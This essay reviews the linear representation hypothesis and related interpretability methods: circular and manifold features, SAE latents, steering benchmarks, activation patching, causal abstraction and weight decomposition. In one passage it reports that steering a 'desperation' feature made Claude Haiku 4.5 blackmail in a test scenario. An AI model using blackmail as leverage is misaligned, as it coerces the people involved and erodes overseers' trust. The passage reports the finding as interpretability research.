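Probes, steering vectors and SAE latents all represent a concept as a single direction. Researchers usually justify this with the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space, which Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found 612 papers that use the term, 447 of them from 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis so they can use linear methods, but do not test it.

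In the strong version of the hypothesis, every feature a network uses is a direction, so a single counterexample refutes it. Almost no experiment could refute the weak version, in which at least some features are directions. The result of a test can also depend on how the researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues give the example of a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for "white stone" and "black stone" were right only 62 to 75% of the time, but probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%.

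### Three senses of "linear"

Even for a single concept, "linear" has at least three meanings. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish them as follows:

- *Subspace.* The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" lies along the same line as the difference between "man" and "woman", and so on for every such pair.
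- *Measurement.* A linear probe can read the concept's value from the activations.
- *Intervention.* Adding a fixed vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that a classifier may separate two values of a concept even if no consistent direction leads from one to the other. For example, a flat boundary might separate pictures of two objects from pictures of three, even though going from two cups to three cups moves the activations in a different direction than going from two dogs to three dogs.

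In a language model's last layer, the subspace and measurement senses are closely linked. The model turns the context $x$ into a vector $\lambda(x)$ and has a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$ that it might produce next. The probability of $y$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)}$, so

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

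The difference between the two word vectors is therefore already a linear probe. If all such pairs differ along the same line, one probe direction works for all of them.

A steering vector must also raise the score of "queen" over "king" without changing, say, the choice between English and French, so it must be at right angles to the difference vectors for language. This is the earlier distinction between a vector for detecting a concept and one for steering with it.

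Whether the two vectors are the same depends on the inner product, the rule by which we compute lengths and angles. Training doesn't favour the usual coordinate-by-coordinate rule, because we can multiply the word vectors by an invertible matrix and undo the change elsewhere in the model, as with word embeddings. For example, two concepts with word differences (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) turns these differences into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, but the model still produces the same text.

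Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product in which concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as gender and language, are at right angles. The earlier example with $\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{d}_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ shows what this achieves. Define the inner product of $u$ and $v$ as $u^\top M v$ with

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 2.125 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $\mathbf{d}_1^\top M \mathbf{d}_2 = 0$, so the two concepts are perpendicular, and $M\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, -0.75)$, which is the detection vector $\mathbf{r}$. Under this inner product, the same vector works for both detection and steering. Nobody has the full list of concepts for a real model, so the researchers estimate $M$ as the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors.

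The researchers tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. For every concept except "thing to part", the word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. The direction from French to Spanish also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the gender direction did not. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". As the researchers added more of the gender vector, "queen" became the most likely and "king" dropped out of the top five.

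These results have two important limits. Lee and colleagues point out that the theory covers only the last layer, whereas most SAEs and steering experiments use earlier ones. Right angles are also weak evidence, because even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) add in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that much of the evidence for the hypothesis, such as cosine similarity, requires an inner product, although none of the usual versions of the hypothesis does.

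### Seven days on a circle

A concept with two values, such as gender, suits a single direction. The days of the week have a different structure, because they repeat. Suppose a layer places them at equal distances around a circle:

| Day | Angle | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
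| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

"Two days later" is then a rotation by 103 degrees, which works for every day:

$$(x, y) \mapsto (-0.22x - 0.97y,\; 0.97x - 0.22y).$$

No fixed steering vector can always move the activation one day ahead. If adding $v$ did this, adding it seven times would lead from Monday back to Monday, so $7v = 0$ and $v$ would be zero. This argument holds in any number of dimensions.

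No single direction can represent the whole concept either. The first coordinate has the same value for Tuesday and Sunday. A slightly tilted axis would give all seven days different values, but in the wrong order, because going around the circle means moving one way along the axis and then back.

A linear probe can still pick out each day. For example, only Monday has a first coordinate above 0.8, and a rotated version of this rule works for each of the other days. So each day passes the measurement test, but "one day later" fails the intervention test.

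### Testing whether a feature has smaller parts

A feature with two coordinates might just be two one-dimensional features side by side. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a test to tell the difference. They call a feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts, $a$ and $b$, which meet at least one of two conditions:

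- *Independence.* Knowing $a$ tells us nothing about $b$, so $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude may come close to this.
- *Mixture.* The points fall into two groups that do not overlap, and $b$ is always zero in one of them. Breeds of dog with a separate direction each are an example.

An irreducible feature cannot be split in either way. Real activations rarely meet the conditions for a split exactly, so the researchers measure how close a feature comes to meeting them. To test for independence, they find the rotation that minimises the mutual information between the parts, which is how much knowing one part helps predict the other. To test for a mixture, they look for the thin, flat band that contains the largest share of the points.

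Seven days arranged on a circle score as irreducible on both measures. If each day is equally likely, the two coordinates share at least 1.95 bits of information under any rotation, out of the 2.81 bits needed to specify a day. A thin band can contain at most two of the seven points, or 29%. For seven breeds with perpendicular directions, the "labrador" coordinate is zero for the other six breeds, so a band can contain 86% of the points. The test would therefore count the days as one feature if they lie on a circle, but as seven if each has its own perpendicular direction.

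To find such features in language models, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, they found circles for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups on the combined measures. The groups also contain a direction for intensity, which changes the radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

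The next experiment tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 questions about days and 125 of the 144 about months. GPT-2 also has circles, but it got only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions right, about what guessing would give. Finding a circle in a model's activations is therefore not enough to show that the model can calculate with it.

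For Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the researchers moved the point on the circle to another day and set everything else in the activation at that word to its average across prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The plane of the circle is therefore enough to represent the day, though the test does not rule out that the model also stores it elsewhere.

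The plane found through SAE latents was also robust across layers. The researchers measured success by how much the new answer's logit exceeded the old one's, where logits are the scores from which the model computes probabilities. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the difference was 2.01 with the SAE plane and 2.58 with a probe trained on the prompts. When they applied both to layer 6, the SAE plane gave a difference of 2.32, while the probe had almost no effect.

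They also placed the activation at points inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, which they take as evidence that the model treats the circle as one two-dimensional feature. But seven separate directions, one for each day, would give the same result if the model picked the day whose direction best matched the point, because distance from the centre would not affect that choice.

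Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and that they found few other interpretable features of this kind. They also regard their circles as linear in one sense, since each lies in a plane. The circles contradict only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional.

### Quantities on curves

Other concepts, such as age, temperature or the number of characters in a line, vary continuously. A representation manifold is a curve or surface in activation space along which such a quantity varies, with nearby points representing similar values. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* acknowledges that the word "manifold" is partly convention and "partly hope", because nobody has shown that real activations satisfy the strict mathematical definition.

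Representing a quantity along a straight line limits what later layers can read from it. If the values 1, 2 and 3 lie in order on a line, a single threshold can separate 1 or 3 from the other two values, but not 2. Bending the line into an arc allows a flat boundary to separate any one of the three. The curve takes up extra dimensions, but it lets later layers read individual values or ranges linearly.

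Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a task that needs such precision. When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a text with lines of fixed width, it has to predict when to start a new line from tokens alone. The model adds up token lengths and represents the current character count as a position on a curve. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text, then twist this curve to estimate how much room is left on the line.

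Gurnee and colleagues also use SAE latents to describe the curve, with each latent active over part of the range. They compare these latents to place cells, brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular location. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found similar latents in open models, whose activations rise and then fall as the position in the line changes. Automatically generated labels often didn't describe these latents' role in counting.

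A neat curve is not necessarily the best one for the task. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning another model, and reports an average error of 4.6 characters after training on line-breaking itself and 7.3 after training towards an idealised helix. Over the full range of counts, the curve in the model trained on line-breaking matched the helix hardly any better than the original model's did.

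### Superposition of whole curves

A real activation contains many concepts at once, so a researcher has to separate the curve for one concept from everything else. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) starts by redefining a concept as a space of possible values with a real-world meaning. Time is a line, the days of the week form a circle, and a concept that is either present or absent has two points. "Monday" is therefore a value of a concept, not a concept itself.

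A layer represents several concepts in superposition, in Modell's sense, if its activation is the sum

$$x = \phi_1(z_1) + \dots + \phi_m(z_m) + \eta(\xi).$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of concept $i$, and $\phi_i$ maps this value to a point on a curve or surface. The last term covers everything else in the input. If each $\phi_i$ is a fixed direction multiplied by a number, we get the usual sum of directions.

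An ordinary probe for release dates looks for a direction along which it can predict the year. Modell's Manifold Probe also learns which functions of the year it can predict:

1. It searches for a function $f$ and a reading vector $w$ such that $w \cdot x + b$ comes as close as possible to $f(z)$. The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, which rules out the useless answer $f = 0$, and the method penalises jagged functions.
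2. It repeats the search for further functions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
3. For each function $f_k$, it predicts the activations from $f_k(z)$. This gives a writing vector $u_k$, much like the pattern-based vectors of Pahde and colleagues.
4. It adds up the results, $\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + \dots$, to get the curve.

The method would need two functions, the cosine and sine of the angle, for equally spaced days on a circle, but only one for a straight line.

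Modell applied the probe to Llama 2-7b, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The most predictable function was close to the year itself, as earlier work with ordinary probes had suggested. After a rotation to make them easier to interpret, the first five functions roughly separated the decades. They explained between 34 and 44% of the variance on new examples, so the separation was far from clean. For 17,381 places in the United States, many of the functions picked out individual states.

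To test whether the model uses the time curve, Modell added the point for a chosen year, multiplied by 100, to the activation at the end of a work's title. This had some success in making the model name a release year close to the chosen one. The effect peaked in layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and disappeared by layer 20.

The method assumes that the year is independent of everything else in the input. This is doubtful for release dates because titles and genres change over time. If rock songs are more common in some decades than others, part of the "time" curve may represent rock music. Steering along the curve could then change the year by making the work seem typical of another decade.

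### How an SAE divides a curve

Each SAE latent represents a single direction, so an SAE needs several latents to represent a curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes two ways it could do this. In capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the curve, and their strengths change smoothly along it. In tiling, each latent responds to one stretch of the curve, like the latents for line position. Tiling can take the form of shattering, where hardly any latents are active together, or dilution, where many redundant latents overlap.

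The researchers first built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, with four present in each input. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and varied how many could be active at once. To measure how well an SAE captured a shape, they selected the few latents whose directions best explained it, using about as many latents as the shape has dimensions. They then reconstructed the shape from these latents alone and calculated the share of variance explained. Capture was best with about four active latents. With fewer, shapes were split across unrelated latents, and with many more, they became diluted.

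They then ran the same test on layer 19 of Llama 3.1-8B, with five SAE designs and known concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. The explained variance kept rising as they included more latents, and levelled off only well beyond the number of dimensions each curve occupies. None of the designs typically captured curves compactly. When the concept was years, most SAEs had some latents that were active for years ending in the same digit, and others that followed the decade.

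Two SAEs may divide the same circle in different places, just as the runs split one plane along different axes. In a comparison limited to points from a known curve, the SAEs' overall coordinates agreed closely, but their individual latents did not.

Finding all the latents that represent one curve is difficult without labels. Grouping latents with similar directions, as Engels and colleagues did, can fail because latents for opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. The researchers instead grouped latents by which tend to be active together and which exclude one another, after accounting for how often each is active. This recovered the groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and revealed an unexpected one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They consider the method a workaround because many latents respond to more than one concept.

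### Counting the concepts in a circle

When a model represents the days of the week as a circle, the circle is one concept if we count variables, two if we count coordinates, and seven if we count days. If we count the latents a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs to cover a full circle around the origin, the answer is at least three, because latents can't have negative strengths and two of them can only reach points between their directions.

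Suppose a layer with 128 dimensions contains 50 such circles, each in its own plane, with all the planes at right angles:

| What we count | One circle | 50 circles | More than 128? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 1 | 50 | No |
| Coordinates | 2 | 100 | No |
| Latents, without negative strengths | 3 or more | 150 or more | Yes |
| Days | 7 | 350 | Yes |

By the usual definition, the layer is in superposition if each day is a feature, but not if each coordinate is. The days have 350 directions, which cannot be linearly independent in 128 dimensions. The circles don't interfere with each other in either case.

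The newer definitions of superposition don't agree either. Engels and colleagues keep the requirement that the features far outnumber the dimensions, but count each irreducible feature once, whatever its shape. Modell's definition requires only that the concepts' contributions be added together, so two circles in a layer with a thousand dimensions would qualify. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* totals the dimensions that the curves occupy and calls the result superposition only if the total exceeds the number of dimensions in the layer. Its own artificial data narrowly fail this test, since the 48 shapes occupy 126 dimensions in a space of 128.

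One reply is that curves do not require a new kind of feature because many local directions can describe them well enough, which is largely true for reconstruction. On a continuous circle, seven evenly spaced latents explain 94% of the variance when only one is active at a time, and 20 explain 99%. If two neighbouring latents can be active together, seven reconstruct the circle perfectly. Someone who only wants to detect mentions of Monday can therefore use one latent and ignore the circle.

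The list of seven latents leaves out the order of the days, although we can recover it from the angles between their directions. Steering is a more serious problem, because a straight path from Monday to Thursday passes within a quarter of the radius of the circle's centre, where no day lies. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* instead moved activations through the average positions of successive values, and the model's predictions changed smoothly, for example through the temperature words from "freezing" to "burning".

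The circle is also the shorter description if the network applies the same rotation to every day. If it has a separate rule for each day, seven directions describe it just as well. Points between two days could help show whether the network uses one rotation or separate rules. A rotation by two days would take a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday to halfway between Wednesday and Thursday, whereas separate rules could send it to one day or the other. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B places "very late on Monday" nearer to Tuesday, so such points occur, but this doesn't show how the model calculates with them.

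### Regions as the units

The polytope view replaces directions with regions. A ReLU neuron is either on or off. As long as the same neurons stay on, a network built from ReLUs and weighted sums behaves like a single linear layer, multiplying its input by fixed numbers and adding constants. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that all inputs with the same on/off pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents.

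*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) proposes these polytopes as the basic units of a network and regions made from them as its larger units. It predicts that a polysemantic direction passes through several regions with one meaning each, and that the boundaries between polytopes reflect boundaries between meanings. It also predicts that polytopes determine where a direction is valid. This would explain why too much steering can fail, since a large step along a direction can leave the regions where later layers treat it as intended and reach regions where they apply a different linear function.

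A different line of work also uses the word "polytope". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a later paper by Park's group, represents a concept with several categories as a polytope in the representation space. It supports this with evidence from more than 900 concepts in two families of language models. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the reported polytopes and right angles appear almost everywhere, including where they should not, so we learn little about a concept by finding them.

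Regions defined by which neurons are on or off suit concepts that don't lie along a direction, such as a cluster surrounded by others, but they don't make concepts easier to count. A network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to $2^{300}$ on/off patterns, more than $10^{90}$. Trained networks produce far fewer regions than theory allows, but nobody would call each one a concept. Researchers have to group the regions by meaning, which requires knowing when two regions mean the same thing.

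## Concepts as what the model uses

One way to test whether two regions of activation space mean the same thing is to check whether they affect the network's behaviour in the same way. On this view, a feature represents a concept only if changing the feature changes the network's behaviour as we would expect from that concept.

The last part of this condition matters because almost any large change to a language model's activations makes its text worse. Strengthening a feature for "French" should produce French text about the same subject. If it produces nonsense, the feature affects the model, but we have no reason to call it "French".

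### Removing, adding and swapping

Ablation removes a feature, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. Steering adds a direction to the activations. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces some of the activations on one input with the corresponding activations from another input.

Ablation can miss features that the model uses, because when a researcher removes one component, others that are normally inactive may take over. It can also produce values that never occur on real inputs. Swaps partly avoid this second problem, since each replacement value comes from a real input.

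*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains swaps using a model that can state where landmarks are. We run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store one component's activations. Then we run it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activations with the stored ones. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component helps the model recall the location.

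We can also swap only the part along one direction. If $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the activations on two inputs and $v$ is a direction, swapping from A into B gives

$$a_B' = a_B + (v\cdot a_A - v\cdot a_B)\,v .$$

Makelov and colleagues use a tiny network that copies a number. It turns the input $x$ into three activations, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes the output as $2h_2 + h_3$. For an input of 1 the activations are (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose we run the network on 1 and swap in one neuron at a time from the run on 5:

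| Neuron swapped | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Only the third neuron passes the test. The first has the same value as the third on every input, so a probe could read the number from either, but the network never uses the first.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

A single swap tests one feature, and causal abstraction extends the idea to a whole algorithm, whose variables serve as the concepts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which the network is given four items and must determine whether "the first two items are equal" and "the last two items are equal" have the same truth value.

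One algorithm for this task computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. For the items (a, a, b, c), the first equality is true and the second is false, so the answer is "no". For (d, e, f, f), the first equality is false. If we put this false value into the first run, both equalities are false and the answer becomes "yes". A network that follows the algorithm should therefore also switch to "yes" when we replace the part of its activations that represents the first equality with the same part from the second run. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

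The variable may not have its own neuron. Distributed alignment search handles this by rotating the axes of activation space, assigning some of the new axes to each variable, and adjusting the rotation until swaps along these axes produce the answers the algorithm predicts. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reports that a simple network trained on the equality task matched an intuitive algorithm exactly, but only along rotated axes.

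This gives "first two items equal" a clearer meaning than a label does, because we know what should happen when we change it. We can also count two concepts as distinct when the algorithm can set them separately. But the researcher has to propose the algorithm.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

Researchers test most concepts in language models by steering, because most of the concepts they look for don't come with an algorithm. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well different methods detect 500 concepts and steer with them in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from automatically generated labels for SAE latents.

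For each concept, the methods that need labelled data received 144 examples, half containing the concept. The detection test used about 72 further passages, some containing a related word in a different sense. The detection score is the chance that a passage with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

To test steering, the researchers changed the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. A fluent essay about the Golden Gate Bridge therefore scores zero if the user asked for a recipe. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other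 half to measure the score.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
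| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

Probes and differences of averages detected concepts equally well, but differences of averages were more than twice as good at steering. This fits the earlier distinction between a vector for reading a concept and one for writing it. Choosing SAE latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Counting words alone scored 0.914 on detection, so a high detection score is weak evidence that a method has found something the model uses.

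Prompting scored highest on the steering test, but a prompt doesn't identify any feature inside the model. The SAEs' low scores are also hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues attribute them partly to poor labels, which often describe single words and miss more abstract meanings.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this explanation with better labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched latents to tags by how often each latent was active in posts with that tag, and excluded latents that scored poorly on a separate measure of their effect on the output. For several forums, the 50 best matches steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but not as well as prompting.

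Leaving out the measure of output effect made only a modest difference. A good match between a latent and a topic therefore predicted the latent's effect on the output, unlike in AxBench. The two results don't contradict each other, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected the best matches from a large pool, whereas AxBench started with a sample of existing labels. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so the new concepts may have been easier. The results suggest that some latents work well for steering the model toward the concepts in their labels, but a typical labelled latent does not.

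### What a feature connects to

Researchers would like to predict which latents will steer a model without testing each one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a preliminary experiment from May with cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict what the feed-forward parts of a model add in later layers. When the model was asked for the colour of grass, it activated two features that both seemed to mean "green". They responded to similar texts and directly promoted similar words. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

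The two features had different effects because they connected to different later features. The one that changed the answer fed into features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other fed into features for hexadecimal colour codes, which software uses to represent colours as numbers. When the researchers asked for the hexadecimal value of green, inhibiting this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

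If the researchers had asked only about grass, they might have concluded that the model ignores the second feature. An intervention that has no effect shows only that the feature doesn't matter for the inputs and behaviour tested.

To test whether connections help in general, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature steered the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group, with a score of 0 if it always put the right one first and 0.5 for guessing. It scored 0.457 when given only the texts that most activate each feature. Adding the words that each feature directly promotes lowered the score to 0.446, adding the later connections instead lowered it to 0.381, and adding both lowered it to 0.355.

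The texts that activate a feature, the usual basis for labels, were therefore barely better than guessing. Connections helped, but there were only ten groups, and the best score is still far from 0. The researchers also compared several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5, using the blackmail scenario from the study of emotion concepts. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than just discussing it, and it was the only one that made the model blackmail.

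### Passing the test through a dormant pathway

A successful intervention can also mislead. In the network that copies a number, the direction halfway between the first two neurons is $v = (0.71, 0.71, 0)$. If we replace the component along $v$ in the run on 1 with the component from the run on 5, the first two activations each increase by 2. The activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if we had swapped the third neuron.

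Yet neither of these neurons normally transmits the number. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second is always zero, though it could affect the output if it changed. The swap uses the variation in the first neuron to make the second nonzero. Makelov and colleagues say such a swap activates a dormant pathway, and call the result an interpretability illusion.

They found an example in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John giving some milk to someone, the model can predict that the next word is "Mary", using a signal about which name came first. The researchers ran distributed alignment search on the neurons of one feed-forward layer and on the hidden state that passes from layer to layer. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the preference reversed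 on average.

| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the feed-forward layer | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without the part the output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping the whole feed-forward layer slightly strengthened the right answer, so the layer doesn't normally carry the signal. But swapping one direction inside it had a large effect. Most of that effect disappeared without the part of the direction that the output weights ignore. Such parts are easy to find because the layer has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model.

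In their reply, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They see these effects as facts about how networks represent information, and they count a direction that changes only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had defended their softer measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component can matter without changing the answer by itself.

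Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. In the copying network, they removed the part of the third neuron's direction that the output ignores, and found that swapping along the rest moved the output only from 1 to 1.8. This result depends on leaving the remaining vector shortened. Rescaling it to length one, as the swap formula requires, raises the output to 5. But the same happens with the misleading direction, so the test doesn't distinguish the two in this network. Their broader point still holds, at least for the toy example.

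Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, because we could rotate the three axes so that the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the number. In GPT-2, the equivalent rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, which makes the alternative description much less natural.

A useful check is to swap the whole activation at the same place. If this has no effect but swapping a learned direction within it does, the network probably doesn't produce that effect by itself. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses this comparison, but also notes that even the hidden-state direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine had a larger effect than the whole state, so a larger effect alone does not prove an illusion.

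### Any network and any algorithm

Distributed alignment search considers only rotations and similar linear changes of axes. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, and a network might represent a variable along a curve or in some more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if researchers allow any invertible map between a layer's activations and the algorithm's variables.

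They proved that, under a few assumptions, an unrestricted map can make every algorithm for a task match every network that solves it. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. The map can then identify the input from its activation, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, and store it on separate axes. After a swap, it can output an activation that produces the predicted answer. Because the map can do this computation itself, a match doesn't show that the network does it.

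The experiments went beyond the theorem by also using networks that could not do the task. The researchers used a flexible map to reach over 80% interchange accuracy for the equality task in an untrained network. They also perfectly matched an algorithm for the "Mary and John" task to Pythia language models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training.

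The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it works on new inputs. In one experiment, the flexible maps failed to match an algorithm that copies the first item, probably because they were still too small. Linear maps remain informative because they can compute less on their own, but it is hard to justify restricting the maps to linear ones without assuming that concepts are linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) found no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do so. But most searches have used linear maps, which would probably miss such cases.

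Even strict limits on the map don't guarantee a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "A or B, but not both". One algorithm can compute this from the intermediate concepts "at least one" and "both", and another from "only A" and "only B".

The network was small enough for an almost exhaustive search. The researchers tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They also found 85 parts of the network that could do the task alone, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. One neuron can fit several concepts. For example, if its activation is the sum of A and B, each 0 or 1, a threshold of 0.5 detects "at least one", and a threshold of 1.5 detects "both".

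The number of explanations rose steeply with network size and fell when the network had to learn up to four tasks at once. Large language models do many things, so they may have fewer competing explanations, but nobody can search these models exhaustively. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them down to one.

Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict and control behaviour. They also attribute the dispute over illusions to a difference in aims. Wu and colleagues value a direction that controls the model, while Makelov and colleagues want to know how the model normally works.

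### Structure that belongs to the data

Researchers run all these tests after finding a candidate feature. Apollo Research's 2025 post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that the search itself may be flawed. Methods that analyze only activations tend to find "features of the activations", which describe the statistics of a layer, instead of "features of the model", which its computation depends on.

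An SAE's latents may not match the concepts a network uses, partly because activations inherit structure from the data. Suppose every input is a pair of numbers that lies on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. The curve will appear in the activations, and an SAE may devote many latents to it, although it plays no part in the computation. Even if the network uses the curve, the SAE may divide it differently from the network. An SAE might use 500 short segments where later layers read only 100 directions, some of them concentrated on a stretch that matters for the task.

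Computation also leaves by-products. The post's example is a network that calculates $x^2$ from several ReLU neurons. For the whole numbers from 0 to 3, three neurons are enough:

$$x^2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2).$$

For $x = 3$, the neurons have the values 3, 2 and 1, and the sum is $3 + 4 + 2 = 9$. The next layer reads only the direction (1, 2, 2). The activations also vary along other directions, and nothing in them marks (1, 2, 2) as special, so we have to look at the next layer's weights to find it. In a network that calculates thousands of such functions in superposition, even the weights would not make the important directions obvious.

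The authors concede in the discussion under the post that this argument is not conclusive. A method might still find the right features from activations alone, but we could not confirm this without checking how the model uses them. They suggest analysing several layers together or decomposing the weights. One reader objected that you can't tell from the weights alone what a model's categories stand for, so the same weights could be safe for one kind of data and unsafe for another.

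### Units in the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for a network's units in its weights, on the grounds that training writes the network's mechanisms there. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), the first version of the method, each unit was a set of weights as large as the whole network, which took a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead split each weight matrix into simple pieces:

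$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top .$$

Each piece measures the activations along $V_c$ and writes the result along $U_c$. There may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can also handle superposition.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, require four properties of a good set of units. The units add up to the original weights, only a few of them matter for each input, and each is as simple as possible. Removing any combination of the units that don't matter for an input, completely or in part, must also leave the output the same. Their method trains against the combinations that change the output most, whereas the previous version tried random ones.

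A matrix that passes two numbers on unchanged shows how this selects units. We can split it into one piece for each number. On the input (5, 0), the second piece contributes nothing, so we can remove it. We could also split the matrix into one piece that reads the sum of the numbers and one that reads their difference. On (5, 0), these contribute (2.5, 2.5) and (2.5, −2.5), so we need both. If the inputs usually contain only one non-zero number, the first split is better because we usually need only one of its pieces.

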